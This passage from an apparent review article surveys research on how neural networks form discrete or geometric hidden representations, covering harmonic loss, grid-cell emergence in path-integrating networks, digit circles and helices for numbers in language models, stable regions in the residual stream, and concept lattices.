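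d_i = ‖w_i - h‖, p_i = d_i^(-n) / Σ_j d_j^(-n)

The loss is still -log p, where p is the probability of the right answer. If two answers are at distances 0.1 and 1, the nearer one has probability 91% when n = 1 and 99% when n = 2. The probability of the right answer reaches 1 when h equals that answer's weight vector, which is a finite point. Variation in h that doesn't affect the dot products leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, but it raises the harmonic loss by keeping h away from that point.

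Baek and colleagues compared harmonic loss with cross-entropy on five small tasks. In one, each symbol stood for a point on a 5 by 5 grid, and the network had to name the fourth corner of a parallelogram from the other three. With harmonic loss, the embeddings almost always formed a flat grid, and two dimensions accounted for all of their variance. With cross-entropy, the grids were distorted or also varied in other dimensions.

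Multilayer perceptrons trained on addition modulo 31 formed a clean circle in almost every run with harmonic loss, but often failed to with cross-entropy. Transformers formed circles about equally often with either loss, though the circles generally accounted for more of the variance with harmonic loss. For the 24 permutations of four objects, one recurring arrangement had six clusters, each a coset of four permutations. Harmonic loss also tended to reduce grokking.

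Tight clusters in the last hidden layer would be weak evidence of spontaneous structure, because the loss is lowest when all hidden states with the same answer coincide. The embeddings, at the input end of the network, are more informative because the loss doesn't specify where they should lie. But harmonic loss changes several things at once, including how scores depend on distance and whether the weights can settle at finite values, so these comparisons don't show which change matters.

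Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, changed only the output layer, replacing Euclidean distance with other measures. In image classifiers, several of these, including Chebyshev distance (the largest difference in any single coordinate), concentrated the variance in fewer dimensions than Euclidean distance did. Compact hidden states therefore don't require Euclidean distance. They also need not be discrete, because a smooth cloud of points can lie in two dimensions.

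Baek and colleagues also trained two versions of GPT-2, a language model with 128 million parameters, one of them with harmonic loss. In that version, word pairs such as "jump" and "jumped" formed better parallelograms for all 12 relations tested, and the two models' final losses were similar. However, the harmonic model's learning rate was ten times higher, so the loss function may not explain the whole difference.

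### Continuous inputs and discrete outputs

When a network receives symbols, its inputs are already discrete. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, instead gave networks two angles that could take any value, encoded as

x = (cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂)

Each of the two angles counted as 1 in the upper half of its circle and 0 in the lower half. The network had to compute a logical function of these two bits, such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1.

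To see what a layer does with the angles, Brandon and colleagues measured how far its hidden state z moves when an angle changes slightly. They collected the results in a matrix with entries

G_ij = ∂z/∂θ_i · ∂z/∂θ_j

In trained networks, G was large near the boundaries between the two halves of each circle and small elsewhere. The weights on the cosines were close to zero, because only the sign of the sine matters.

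A single unit with output tanh(5 sin θ) maps most angles to values close to 1 or -1. The output is above 0.9 or below -0.9 for 81% of all angles. Increasing θ from 0 by 0.1 radians (about 6°) raises the output by 0.46, but the same increase from 90° changes it by less than 0.00001.

Brandon and colleagues compared XOR, AND and OR. The output layer's sensitivity changed to match each function, while the hidden layer stayed sensitive to the same boundaries between 0 and 1. For XOR, a network with two hidden layers discretised the angles in the first and performed the logic afterwards. A network with one hidden layer was about equally accurate but combined the two steps. Discretising before computing therefore depends on having enough layers. It also depends on small initial weights, since networks with large ones formed less orderly hidden states and failed on a held-out part of the input space.

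The hidden states cannot separate completely in this task because the angles vary continuously and the network is a continuous function. Turning an angle from one half of its circle to the other moves the hidden state along a continuous path, so the hidden states form two densely occupied areas joined by a thinly occupied bridge. All the tasks had yes-or-no outputs, so the experiments also don't compare these networks with ones trained to produce continuous outputs.

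Adding noise to the inputs makes hidden states less discrete, whereas Oliva and Lago-Fernández found that noise inside the network makes them more discrete. When Brandon and colleagues added random errors to the angles during training, the hidden states changed more gradually across the boundaries. Near a boundary, a noisy angle does not determine the right answer, so the best output is a probability between 0 and 1. Alleman and colleagues found that with enough input noise, tanh networks kept the arrangement of their inputs, much as ReLU networks do. Saturation can suppress noise that enters at a hidden unit but cannot recover information that noise has already removed from the input.

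### Discreteness by design

Designers can also force hidden states to be discrete. In 1993 Zeng, Goodman and Smyth introduced self-clustering recurrent networks, which replace each unit's activation with one of a few fixed values at every step. In vector quantisation, the network replaces a whole hidden vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training needs a substitute gradient, such as the slope of a smooth function.

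Rounding prevents small errors from accumulating. In the earlier example of counting modulo 3, errors of 0.2° per turn added up. A network that rounded to the nearest of the three correct angles after every turn would never be off by more than 0.2°. The example shows why discrete states are useful, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces them.

Even when a method forces hidden states to take discrete values, the training data still affects whether each coordinate represents a single variable. Dorrell and colleagues tested quantised latent autoencoding, which restricts each coordinate of the hidden state to a small set of values and penalises large weights. On images of three-dimensional scenes, removing the combinations in which variables took extreme values together caused more mixing of variables within coordinates than comparable changes to the data that kept those combinations.

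### Pressures compared

The table combines these results with the earlier sections' results on initial weights and weight decay. The evidence is strongest where an experiment changed a single condition and the hidden states changed as predicted.

| Training condition | Effect on hidden states | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in hidden units | Saturated units and tight clusters that recover from disturbance | Moderate: little direct comparison with the same network without noise |
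| Noise on inputs | More gradual boundaries, less merging in tanh networks | Strong in small networks: experiments varied the noise level alone |
| Activation function that is flat at both ends | Inputs with the same answer move together | Strong: the clipped ReLU isolates this property |
| Two independent yes-or-no outputs | Parallelogram | Exact in a simplified theory, moderate in image classifiers |
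| Non-negative activations with energy costs | Separate modules, which may be continuous | Strong in small networks: removing one constraint or one data point changes the result |
| Harmonic loss | More regular grids and circles | Moderate on small tasks, weak for GPT-2 because the learning rate also differed |
| Yes-or-no outputs from continuous inputs | Two dense areas joined by a thin bridge | Moderate: no comparison with continuous outputs |
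| Small initial weights and enough data | State merger | Strong for parity: varying either one moves networks across a sharp boundary |
| Weight decay | Fewer stray frequencies in modular addition | Moderate: it affects the timing, but networks can generalise without it |
| Rounding built into the network | Exactly discrete states | None for emergence, because the designer imposes the structure |

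## Networks trained to track position

The lattices and circles described so far appeared in networks whose inputs were whole numbers or symbols, so part of their regularity could have come from the data. Position in a room varies continuously, so any lattice in a network that tracks position can't have come from discrete inputs.

### Path integration and grid cells

Path integration means updating an estimate of one's position from one's own movement, without landmarks:

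x_t = x_{t-1} + v_t

where v_t is the displacement at step t. In the usual experiment, a simulated animal wanders around a square box 2.2 metres wide. A recurrent network receives the starting position and then only the velocities, and has to output the position at every step.

Researchers compare the trained units with two kinds of neuron in mammals. Place cells fire at one or a few locations, while grid cells fire at many locations that form a triangular lattice. Researchers usually call this lattice hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are grouped into modules with different lattice spacings. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts.

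To look for grid cells in a network, researchers average each unit's activation at every location in the box to make a rate map, which shows where the unit is active. A lattice in a rate map is therefore a pattern of locations, not of hidden states. Suppose every unit's activation repeats every 50 cm along a corridor. The hidden state is then the same at 10 cm, 60 cm and 110 cm, and it goes around a closed loop once every 50 cm. The simulated animal can stop anywhere, so the hidden states fill the whole loop. In two dimensions the activations repeat in two directions, so the hidden states of one module (a group of units with the same grid spacing and orientation) form a continuous torus rather than a discrete set.

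*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this in a trained network with 4,096 units. The researchers collected hidden states that stayed nearly constant while the animal stood still. These states formed a surface with one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, which is the signature of a torus. Across all the units, the surface closed up on itself only approximately, because if it closed exactly, positions one grid spacing apart would share a hidden state and the network could not distinguish them. The network also contained many units with irregular rate maps, which helped the output layer identify positions.

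Because the torus is a continuous surface of stable states, the network can correct errors that push the hidden state off it, but not errors that move the hidden state along it to another valid position.

### The first reports

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained tanh networks to output the animal's coordinates. Some units developed grid-like rate maps, but the lattice was square in a square box and hexagonal in a triangular one. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, published the same year, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network. Their grid-like units were in a layer with 50% dropout, between an LSTM and the output. They concluded that such patterns emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate".

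The grid score, the usual measure of these patterns, is high when a rate map has sixfold symmetry. Sorscher and colleagues found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher than smoothed random noise. Grid scores therefore need to be compared with a baseline, as with clusters in untrained networks.

### How a target code can produce hexagons

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues explained why some networks learn square patterns, while others learn hexagonal or irregular ones. Their networks output a place code instead of coordinates. Each output unit has a preferred location, and its target activity depends on the animal's distance from that location.

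Let P contain the target activity of every output unit at every location, G the activity of the hidden units at the same locations, and W the output weights. Training minimises ‖P - GW‖². If W is the best possible and the columns of G are perpendicular and of length 1, this is equivalent to maximising

Tr(GᵀΣG), with Σ = PPᵀ

The matrix Σ measures how similar the target code is at each pair of locations. When this similarity depends only on the distance between the locations, the best rate maps are combinations of plane waves (parallel stripes across the box), and the strongest waves in Σ are the most useful.

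If the target activity is a broad Gaussian bump, the longest waves are the strongest. The longest ones that fit in a square box run parallel to its walls, and adding two of them gives a square grid, as Cueva and Wei found. Subtracting a wider bump from the first removes the longest waves and gives a "centre-surround" target, with an excited centre and an inhibited ring around it. The strongest remaining waves all have about the same intermediate wavelength, but they can run in any direction. Any mixture of them works equally well, so the rate maps are irregular.

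A penalty on negative activity breaks the tie. Sorscher and colleagues expanded the penalty in powers of a unit's activity g. The first term that can favour one mixture over another is the cubic one, and it is nonzero only for sets of three waves whose wave vectors (arrows giving their direction and frequency) satisfy

k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0

Three arrows of equal length can sum to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle. The three sets of stripes then cross at 60°, and their crests meet at the points of a triangular lattice. With a wavelength of 40 cm, these points are about 46 cm apart.

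This triangular arrangement suits units that cannot be negative because it needs a smaller added constant than a square one to stay above zero. Three such waves of height 1 add up to values between -1.5 and 3, while two waves at right angles, which form a square lattice, add up to values between -2 and 2. When both patterns are scaled to a variance of 1, the minimum is -1.22 for the triangular lattice and -2 for the square one. The same reduction in the added constant determined which variables should share a unit in the energy-cost experiments.

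Sorscher and colleagues obtained hexagonal grids in three architectures using centre-surround targets and non-negative units. One was a single-layer network that received the place code directly and had no velocity input, so it did no path integration.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often training networks on path integration produces grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, optimisers and target codes. Most tracked position to within 10 cm, but few developed such units, even though one unit with a grid score above 0.8 was enough for a network to count. The search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so grids are probably even rarer among all networks that can do the task.

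Whether a network learned grids depended on how its target encoded position. Networks learned grids from a particular centre-surround target, the difference of two softmaxes, but not from coordinates or Gaussian bumps. Earlier papers had described the target as a difference of two Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used softmaxes, and Schaeffer and colleagues got no grids from the equal-height version. The theory of Sorscher and colleagues explains why. A softmax gives the narrow and wide bumps the same total, so the longest waves cancel when one bump is subtracted from the other. With equal heights, a bump twice as wide has four times the total, and the longest waves remain the strongest.

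The theory was less successful at predicting which centre-surround targets would work. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks with difference-of-Gaussians targets within the range the theory allows. Only one scored better than networks with the softmax target, and two others with the same settings as that network but different random seeds scored poorly.

They also gave the output units several preferred locations each and bumps of varying width, as real place cells have. The networks tracked position just as accurately, but the hexagonal grids disappeared. The single-layer network had already produced these grids without path integration, so in these models the grids depend on how the target outputs encode position rather than on path integration. The width of the target bumps also sets the grid spacing, and almost every network learned only one grid module.

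### The reply and the answer to it

Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). Their critics, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, summarise the reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By the critics' account, Sorscher and colleagues treated the criticism as a charge of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that their 2019 theory already covered the failures. The critics say they also reported that grids persisted when the target width varied between 11 and 13 cm, and provided new code in which Gaussian targets produced lattices.

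Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated their sweep of widths, from 8 to 20 cm, with networks as large as those in the reply. The grids were again highly sensitive to width. The new code for Gaussian targets, which used an architecture like that of Banino and colleagues with 50% dropout, produced square lattices. Reducing the dropout or changing the optimiser removed the lattices without making the network worse at tracking position. Replacing tanh with ReLU, which should favour hexagons over squares, raised the scores for both, but more for squares.

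The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Sorscher and colleagues call both non-negative activity and centre-surround outputs essential in the brief summary of their 2023 article, although they mention only the first in its list of highlights. Their theory correctly identifies the conditions a network needs to form a hexagonal grid. But many networks that meet those conditions still don't form one, so the theory doesn't reliably predict the result of training.

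In a review of the field, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) question whether a centre-surround target is a reasonable assumption about the brain. They point out that the need for particular parameters does not rule out the models, since the brain could use them. They consider the target's shape a more serious problem, because ordinary Gaussian bumps fit real place cells better.

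### Several modules without a place code

Another approach replaces the place code with general requirements for a good code. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, required that each movement Δx have its own matrix T, which updates the code correctly from any starting position:

g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

With N units, such a code can contain fewer than N/2 different waves. Dorrell and colleagues also required activity to be non-negative and bounded, and minimised

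L = ∬ exp(-‖g(x) - g(x′)‖² / 2σ²) χ(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′

The exponential is large when two positions have codes closer than about σ. The factor χ reduces the weight of pairs that are close together in space, and p gives more weight to positions the animal visits often. Once two codes are well separated, moving them further apart barely improves the objective, so the optimisation mainly separates positions that are still easy to confuse.

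The best codes consisted of several hexagonal modules, with simple frequency ratios within each module but not between modules. A single unit can avoid negative values most efficiently by combining waves whose frequencies are in simple ratios. Shifted copies of the unit use the same waves, and together they make up a module. Between modules, however, simple ratios are inefficient because they make the joint code repeat sooner. Along a line, modules with periods of 20 cm and 40 cm give a joint code that repeats every 40 cm, while periods of 30 cm and 40 cm give one that repeats only every 120 cm, just as remainders modulo 3 and 4 together identify a number modulo 12.

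Dorrell and colleagues optimised the codes directly, without training a recurrent network. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network without target positions, applying the losses to its hidden states. According to Dorrell and Whittington, these losses rewarded separate codes for different positions, preserved short distances and limited activity. The network formed several modules, and the units within each module had aligned lattices.

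This result answers the objection that the place code already contained the grid. The experimenters still influenced the result, because they knew what grid cells look like when they chose the losses. But the choice was not entirely after the fact, since in 2022 Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had already listed properties they expected to be sufficient, including non-negative activity, high capacity and error correction.

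### Which units track position

The units that show a lattice are not necessarily the ones that do the integration. Sorscher and colleagues found that removing the most grid-like units from their network made its position estimates much worse, while removing irregular units had little effect. But Dorrell and Whittington describe two other studies in which similar networks could still integrate without their grid units. Units with striped rate maps, called band cells, seemed to do the integration instead.

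*Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* (Chu et al., 2025) traced the flow of information by cutting connections between groups of units. Velocity went first to the band cells. Band and grid cells then integrated it together, and the grid cells passed the location to the output. This could partly explain the conflicting results, since removing grid units might damage the output even if the band cells still hold the right position.

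Newer models vary the objective further. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes the "spontaneous formation" of hexagonal patterns in a network trained both to integrate its movements and to predict its future sensory state. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), a recurrent network learns to predict its next sensory observation from its movements and distorted earlier observations. Each unit must either excite or inhibit all the units it connects to. Grid and place cells emerge together, but place cells dominate under some settings. Connecting a network that learns grid cells to one that learns place cells did not produce both.

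### Task, objective or experimenter

Dorrell and Whittington varied the task and the loss separately, using non-negative codes with few units:

| Loss | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding greater separation between codes that are already distinct | Place cells with one location each | One grid module |
| Stops rewarding separation once codes are distinct | Place cells with several locations each | Several grid modules |

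When there were more units than positions to distinguish, all four combinations produced place cells. Whether a grid forms therefore depends on the combination of the task, the loss and a shortage of units. The experiments in the table used the loss that Dorrell and colleagues introduced, as did the multi-module network of Schaeffer and colleagues, so the two successes are not fully independent.

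A referee's comment on *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, published by the journal eLife, identifies a risk of circular reasoning. Researchers can fix the biological constraints in advance and treat the appearance of a grid as support for a claim about what grids are for, or they can start from a known purpose and search for the constraints that produce grids. If they adjust both the constraints and the assumed purpose until a grid appears, the result doesn't establish either one.

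Different features of a grid also have different causes. In the models with a place code, the experimenter's choice of target width sets the spacing. Hexagons can appear without path integration, but Dorrell and Whittington report that the lattices of different units then tend to fall into two groups, rotated 30° from each other. Adding path integration aligns the lattices under several different losses. Alignment makes the position estimate easy to update, because a given movement always passes activity from one unit to the same next unit, wherever the animal is. The alignment of units within a module is therefore better evidence of path integration's influence than the hexagonal shape is.

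## Numbers, digits and concepts inside language models

In the grid-cell experiments, researchers chose the target outputs, and much of the structure followed from that choice. Developers train language models to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a number) in ordinary text, and that objective doesn't specify how a model should store the number 375. Researchers have nevertheless found orderly codes for numbers in these models. Some of this order may come from the text itself, because people write numbers in digits.

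### A circle for each digit

Arithmetic mistakes give one clue to how language models represent numbers. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B. Most wrong answers missed by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, for example, 823 or 633 is a more likely mistake than 834.

The model also had to say which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model stored numbers as noisy positions along a line, it should have made the fewest errors on the hundreds.

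Levy and Geva then trained probes, small models that predict a quantity from hidden states. Each probe maps the hidden state linearly to a plane, where the targets for the b possible digits in base b are evenly spaced points on a circle. The angle of the output gives the predicted digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others, with no number above 2,000. The table shows how often the probes got every digit right, averaged over all but the earliest layers.

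| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 13% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% |
| 2000 | 0% | 0% |

Base 2000 treats the whole number as one digit. Its failure is weak evidence against a code for the whole value, because 2,000 points on a circle are only 0.18° apart, while ten digits are 36° apart. Bases 9 and 11 are fairer comparisons, since they allow almost the same error as base 10. Base 5 may do fairly well because 5 divides 10.

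Mistral splits every number into single digits, so its input already contains the digits. Llama has one token for each number from 0 to 999, and nothing in the token for 375 indicates that the number contains a 7. The digit circles in Llama must therefore come from training. Llama's probes, without further training, also decoded the words "zero" to "fifty" with up to 68.6% accuracy.

To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva reflected a hidden state through the centre of one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10. For example, changing the tens digit of 375 this way should give 325. They made the change at layer 3 on prompts such as "375 + 0", covering every number below 1,000. The output was exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases and close to it in about half. An equivalent change based on a linear code for the value gave the exact result less than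 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact results suggests that the model also stores the number in other forms or had already copied it elsewhere.

Levy and Geva suggest that digit codes are useful because they resist noise. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 if a model stores the value directly. If it stores each digit as a point on a circle, that point has to move more than 18° before it is nearer to another digit.

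### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a single formula to the hidden states of the numbers from 0 to 99:

h(a) = C (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), ..., sin(2πa/100))

C is a fitted matrix, and the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first term places the numbers along a line and the others wrap them around circles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix. Whole numbers occupy two points on the circle with period 2, one for even numbers and one for odd, and a hundred points on the circle with period 100, spaced 3.6° apart.

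"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers as helices. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of two-number sums correctly, respectively. In GPT-J, the researchers replaced the hidden state of the first number in a sum with that of another number and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 8.34 with the real hidden state, 7.21 with a vector from the helix formula, 6.13 with an approximation built from the main directions in which the hidden states vary, and 3.09 with a polynomial in the number.

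A formula with this many terms might fit any data, so the researchers also fitted it to the numbers in shuffled order, and that version had no causal effect. Removing the helix directions from the hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state.

The helix restored less of the right answer than the approximation from the main directions did on other tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x - a = 0. The hidden states must therefore contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

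Later layers of GPT-J contain a helix for a + b at the position where the model produces its answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the model adds angles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. Nikankin and colleagues attribute addition in the same three models to a set of heuristics that specific neurons carry out. The two explanations may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to every even total follows a simple heuristic and also contributes to the circle with period 2.

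### Where the periods come from

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports waves in the number embeddings of several models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe based on such waves decodes numbers almost perfectly in several open models, although OLMo 2 32B does not fit the pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) traces the waves through every layer of six models from three families.

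*Convergent Evolution* extends the search to newer models, including GPT-OSS, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-Linear. All have strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in their number embeddings. But counts of how often each number occurs in the training text have the same waves, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Strong waves can therefore appear without any useful code for digits.

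A one-dimensional example shows why. Write each number from 0 to 99 as n = 10m + r, where r is the last digit, and let its embedding be r + Bm. If B is 0.01, the numbers that end in 7 lie between 7.00 and 7.09, well away from the rest. If B is 1, 17 and 8 both have the embedding 8, so numbers with different last digits overlap. The average embeddings for successive last digits are 1 apart in both cases, so each wave with period 10 or a fraction of it has the same strength in both.

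The researchers trained several models with about 300 million parameters on the same text and used linear probes to predict remainders from the embeddings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 96 for remainders modulo 2 and 85 modulo 10. An LSTM scored close to 0 even though its embeddings had a stronger wave at period 10. Even the transformer scored close to chance for remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9.

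Replacing every number in the transformer's training text with a random one, drawn with the same overall frequencies, left the waves intact but reduced the probe scores to chance. Swapping the numbers in one passage for those in another reduced the modulo 10 score from 85 to 29. The transformer therefore learns the readable code mostly from how numbers occur with words and with each other.

Arithmetic can also produce such a code, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. In nine-digit addition with three digits per token, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, including any carry. Transformers trained from scratch on this task developed almost perfect codes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted in a single token, the codes varied from run to run and probes for the remainders stayed near chance. Training on base-15 addition instead gave readable remainders modulo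 3, 5 and 15. The periods of these codes therefore reflect how people write numbers, how the tokenizer splits them and what the network does with them.

### Readable circles that a model does not use

Later layers may not use a quantity that a probe can read from the hidden state. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B can find the circle of months at the word "August" in every layer. When the model is asked which month comes six months after August, it combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last position in the prompt. At that position, the probe finds no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition is done.

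The researchers copied the part of the layer-18 hidden state that encodes the answer into an ordinary addition problem. The model then usually answered 14, the sum of 6 and 8, and sometimes 114. It also gave different answers for totals of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. So at layer 18, the total has not yet wrapped around at 12.

The model does use other circles in the calculation. Researchers trained probes for periods such as 2, 5 and 10 on ordinary addition, then used them to change the model's internal representation of the total in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted as expected, although the changes had to be ten times the normal strength. Switching off 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%.

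Probes also find only the kind of code that researchers look for. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) cites evidence that models encode the value of a whole number along a line on a logarithmic scale. A model could have both this smooth code and the digit circles, and use them for different tasks.

### Digits and carries in multiplication

Small models trained for one task make it easier to relate a model's internal code to its success at the task. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two-layer transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers. Accuracy stayed below 1% with ordinary training but reached 100% when the training data included worked steps that they gradually removed.

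In the successful model, the ten output digits sat at the corners of a pentagonal prism. One direction separated even digits from odd ones. The other two placed digit n at an angle of 72n°, so the even digits formed one pentagon and the odd digits another. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, had the same angle and sat directly opposite each other on the two pentagons. The failed model's hidden states had no obvious pattern.

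Inside the successful model, some attention heads looked at one digit from each number and added their vectors in fixed proportions, roughly

αA_i + (1 - α)B_j

If α is well above one half, the first digit determines one of ten clusters and the second determines a position within it. The positions within each cluster are arranged in the same shape as the clusters themselves. The sum identifies the pair of digits, and later parts of the network can compute their product from it.

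The model also needs carries from earlier columns. Bai and colleagues could read the running total for each column from the successful model's hidden states much more accurately than from the failed model's. When they added a training loss for predicting this total, a model learned the task without worked steps. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports an explicit code for carries in a small multiplication model when the numbers are suitably formatted. These results don't show that a general language model multiplies this way.

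### Stable regions

Digit circles describe where hidden states lie. Another line of research asks how the later layers respond when a hidden state moves. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the hidden states A and B that two prompts produced after the first layer and moved gradually from one to the other. At each point they measured the change in the final hidden state:

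d(α) = ‖F(A) - F(A + α(B - A))‖

F stands for the remaining layers, and α runs from 0 to 1. For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", d barely changed at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "mist" and "dust", d rose almost in a straight line, which the researchers interpret as movement within one region.

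The jumps were absent in untrained models and grew sharper with training and model size in the OLMo and Qwen2 families. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma. The regions seem much larger than the pieces on which a network is exactly or nearly linear, since hundreds or thousands of units changed sign while a hidden state crossed one boundary.

Stable regions are different from clusters. Suppose hidden states are spread evenly from -1 to 1 and the next layer computes tanh(20x). The inputs have no clusters, but the layer has two stable regions and maps 85% of the inputs to within 0.005 of -1 or 1, so its outputs form two clusters. A layer that computes 3x has no stable regions, even if all its inputs lie in two tight clusters. Researchers can find clusters if they know where real inputs put the hidden state, but to find stable regions they need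 to move it to places that real inputs may never reach.

*Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, a later post on the same effect, points out that these flat stretches raise questions about whether models represent features continuously. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared real hidden states with artificial ones in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models. They moved a vector of constant length around a circle that passed through two real hidden states, and measured how fast the output of several layers changed. The output changed slowly near each real state and quickly between them, as if a barrier separated them.

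Artificial hidden states with the same average and spread as real ones usually had no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As artificial states passed through more layers, their lengths also began to change like those of real states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers pull unusual states back towards normal ones.

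This correction is weaker than that of a recurrent network that holds one of two states for thousands of steps. Where the output changes slowly, the layers stretch distances less than elsewhere, but the distances may still grow. There could also be nearly as many regions as contexts, if almost any two unrelated passages produce hidden states with a barrier between them. Neither study counted the regions. Finding barriers is therefore not enough to produce a short list of states from which to write a program.

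### A lattice of concepts

Xiong's Lattice Representation Hypothesis divides the hidden space in another way, with one boundary for each attribute. The method comes from formal concept analysis, which starts from a table of objects and yes-or-no attributes:

| Bird | Has feathers | Flies | Eats fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sparrow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penguin | Yes | No | Yes |
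| Ostrich | Yes | No | No |

A concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, provided no other object has all those attributes. Flying birds (osprey and sparrow) and fish-eating birds (osprey and penguin) are two concepts. Their meet requires the attributes of both, so it contains only the osprey. Their join requires only the attributes they have in common, here feathers, so it contains all four birds, including the ostrich, which is in neither original concept.

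In a language model, the table marks an object as having an attribute if the object's hidden state exceeds a threshold along that attribute's direction. Suppose the first coordinate measures flying, the second measures eating fish, and both thresholds are 0. An osprey at (2.3, 1.1) has both attributes, and it would still have both at (0.4, 5.7), so the concepts can form a lattice without the points lying on a grid.

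Xiong proves that these thresholds always produce a lattice of concepts. The proof requires only a yes-or-no table, so it would also hold for random vectors and random directions. The evidence about language models therefore comes from how well the directions recover real attributes and categories.

To test this, Xiong took words for animals, plants, food, events and cognition from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and used GPT-4o to choose the attributes and fill in the tables. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the fitted directions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 70 and 83 at recovering the attributes, while random directions scored between 45 and 50. Scores for recovering which categories contain which others ranged from 57 to 77 and were higher than those of a simpler method based on averages in 14 of 15 comparisons. These results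 show that many attributes are linearly readable, at least as GPT-4o labels them, but not that the models use the thresholds in their own calculations.

The evidence for meet and join is weaker. For the meet of "horse" and "zebra", the method's top suggestions include "pony" and "stallion", neither of which is a zebra. The scoring formulas may be partly responsible. For each attribute, they use the smaller of the two concepts' values for a meet and the larger for a join. But by Xiong's definition, a meet must have the attributes of both concepts. For flying birds and fish-eating birds, using the smaller values would leave only feathers, which describes their join.

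## Replacing hidden states with symbolic formulas

Unlike probing, substitution tests whether a network uses the structure in its hidden states. Researchers write a formula that computes a vector from the symbols in the input, replace the network's hidden state with this vector, and check whether the network still gives the right answer. They can also change one part of the vector, such as the part that encodes which word is the subject, and check whether the output changes to match.

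### Fillers and roles

A formula that only adds word vectors would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same code. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product representation, which describes a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is a table containing the product of each entry of f with each entry of r. For f = (2, -1) and r = (1, 3), its rows are (2, 6) and (-1, -3). The sum of the tables for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

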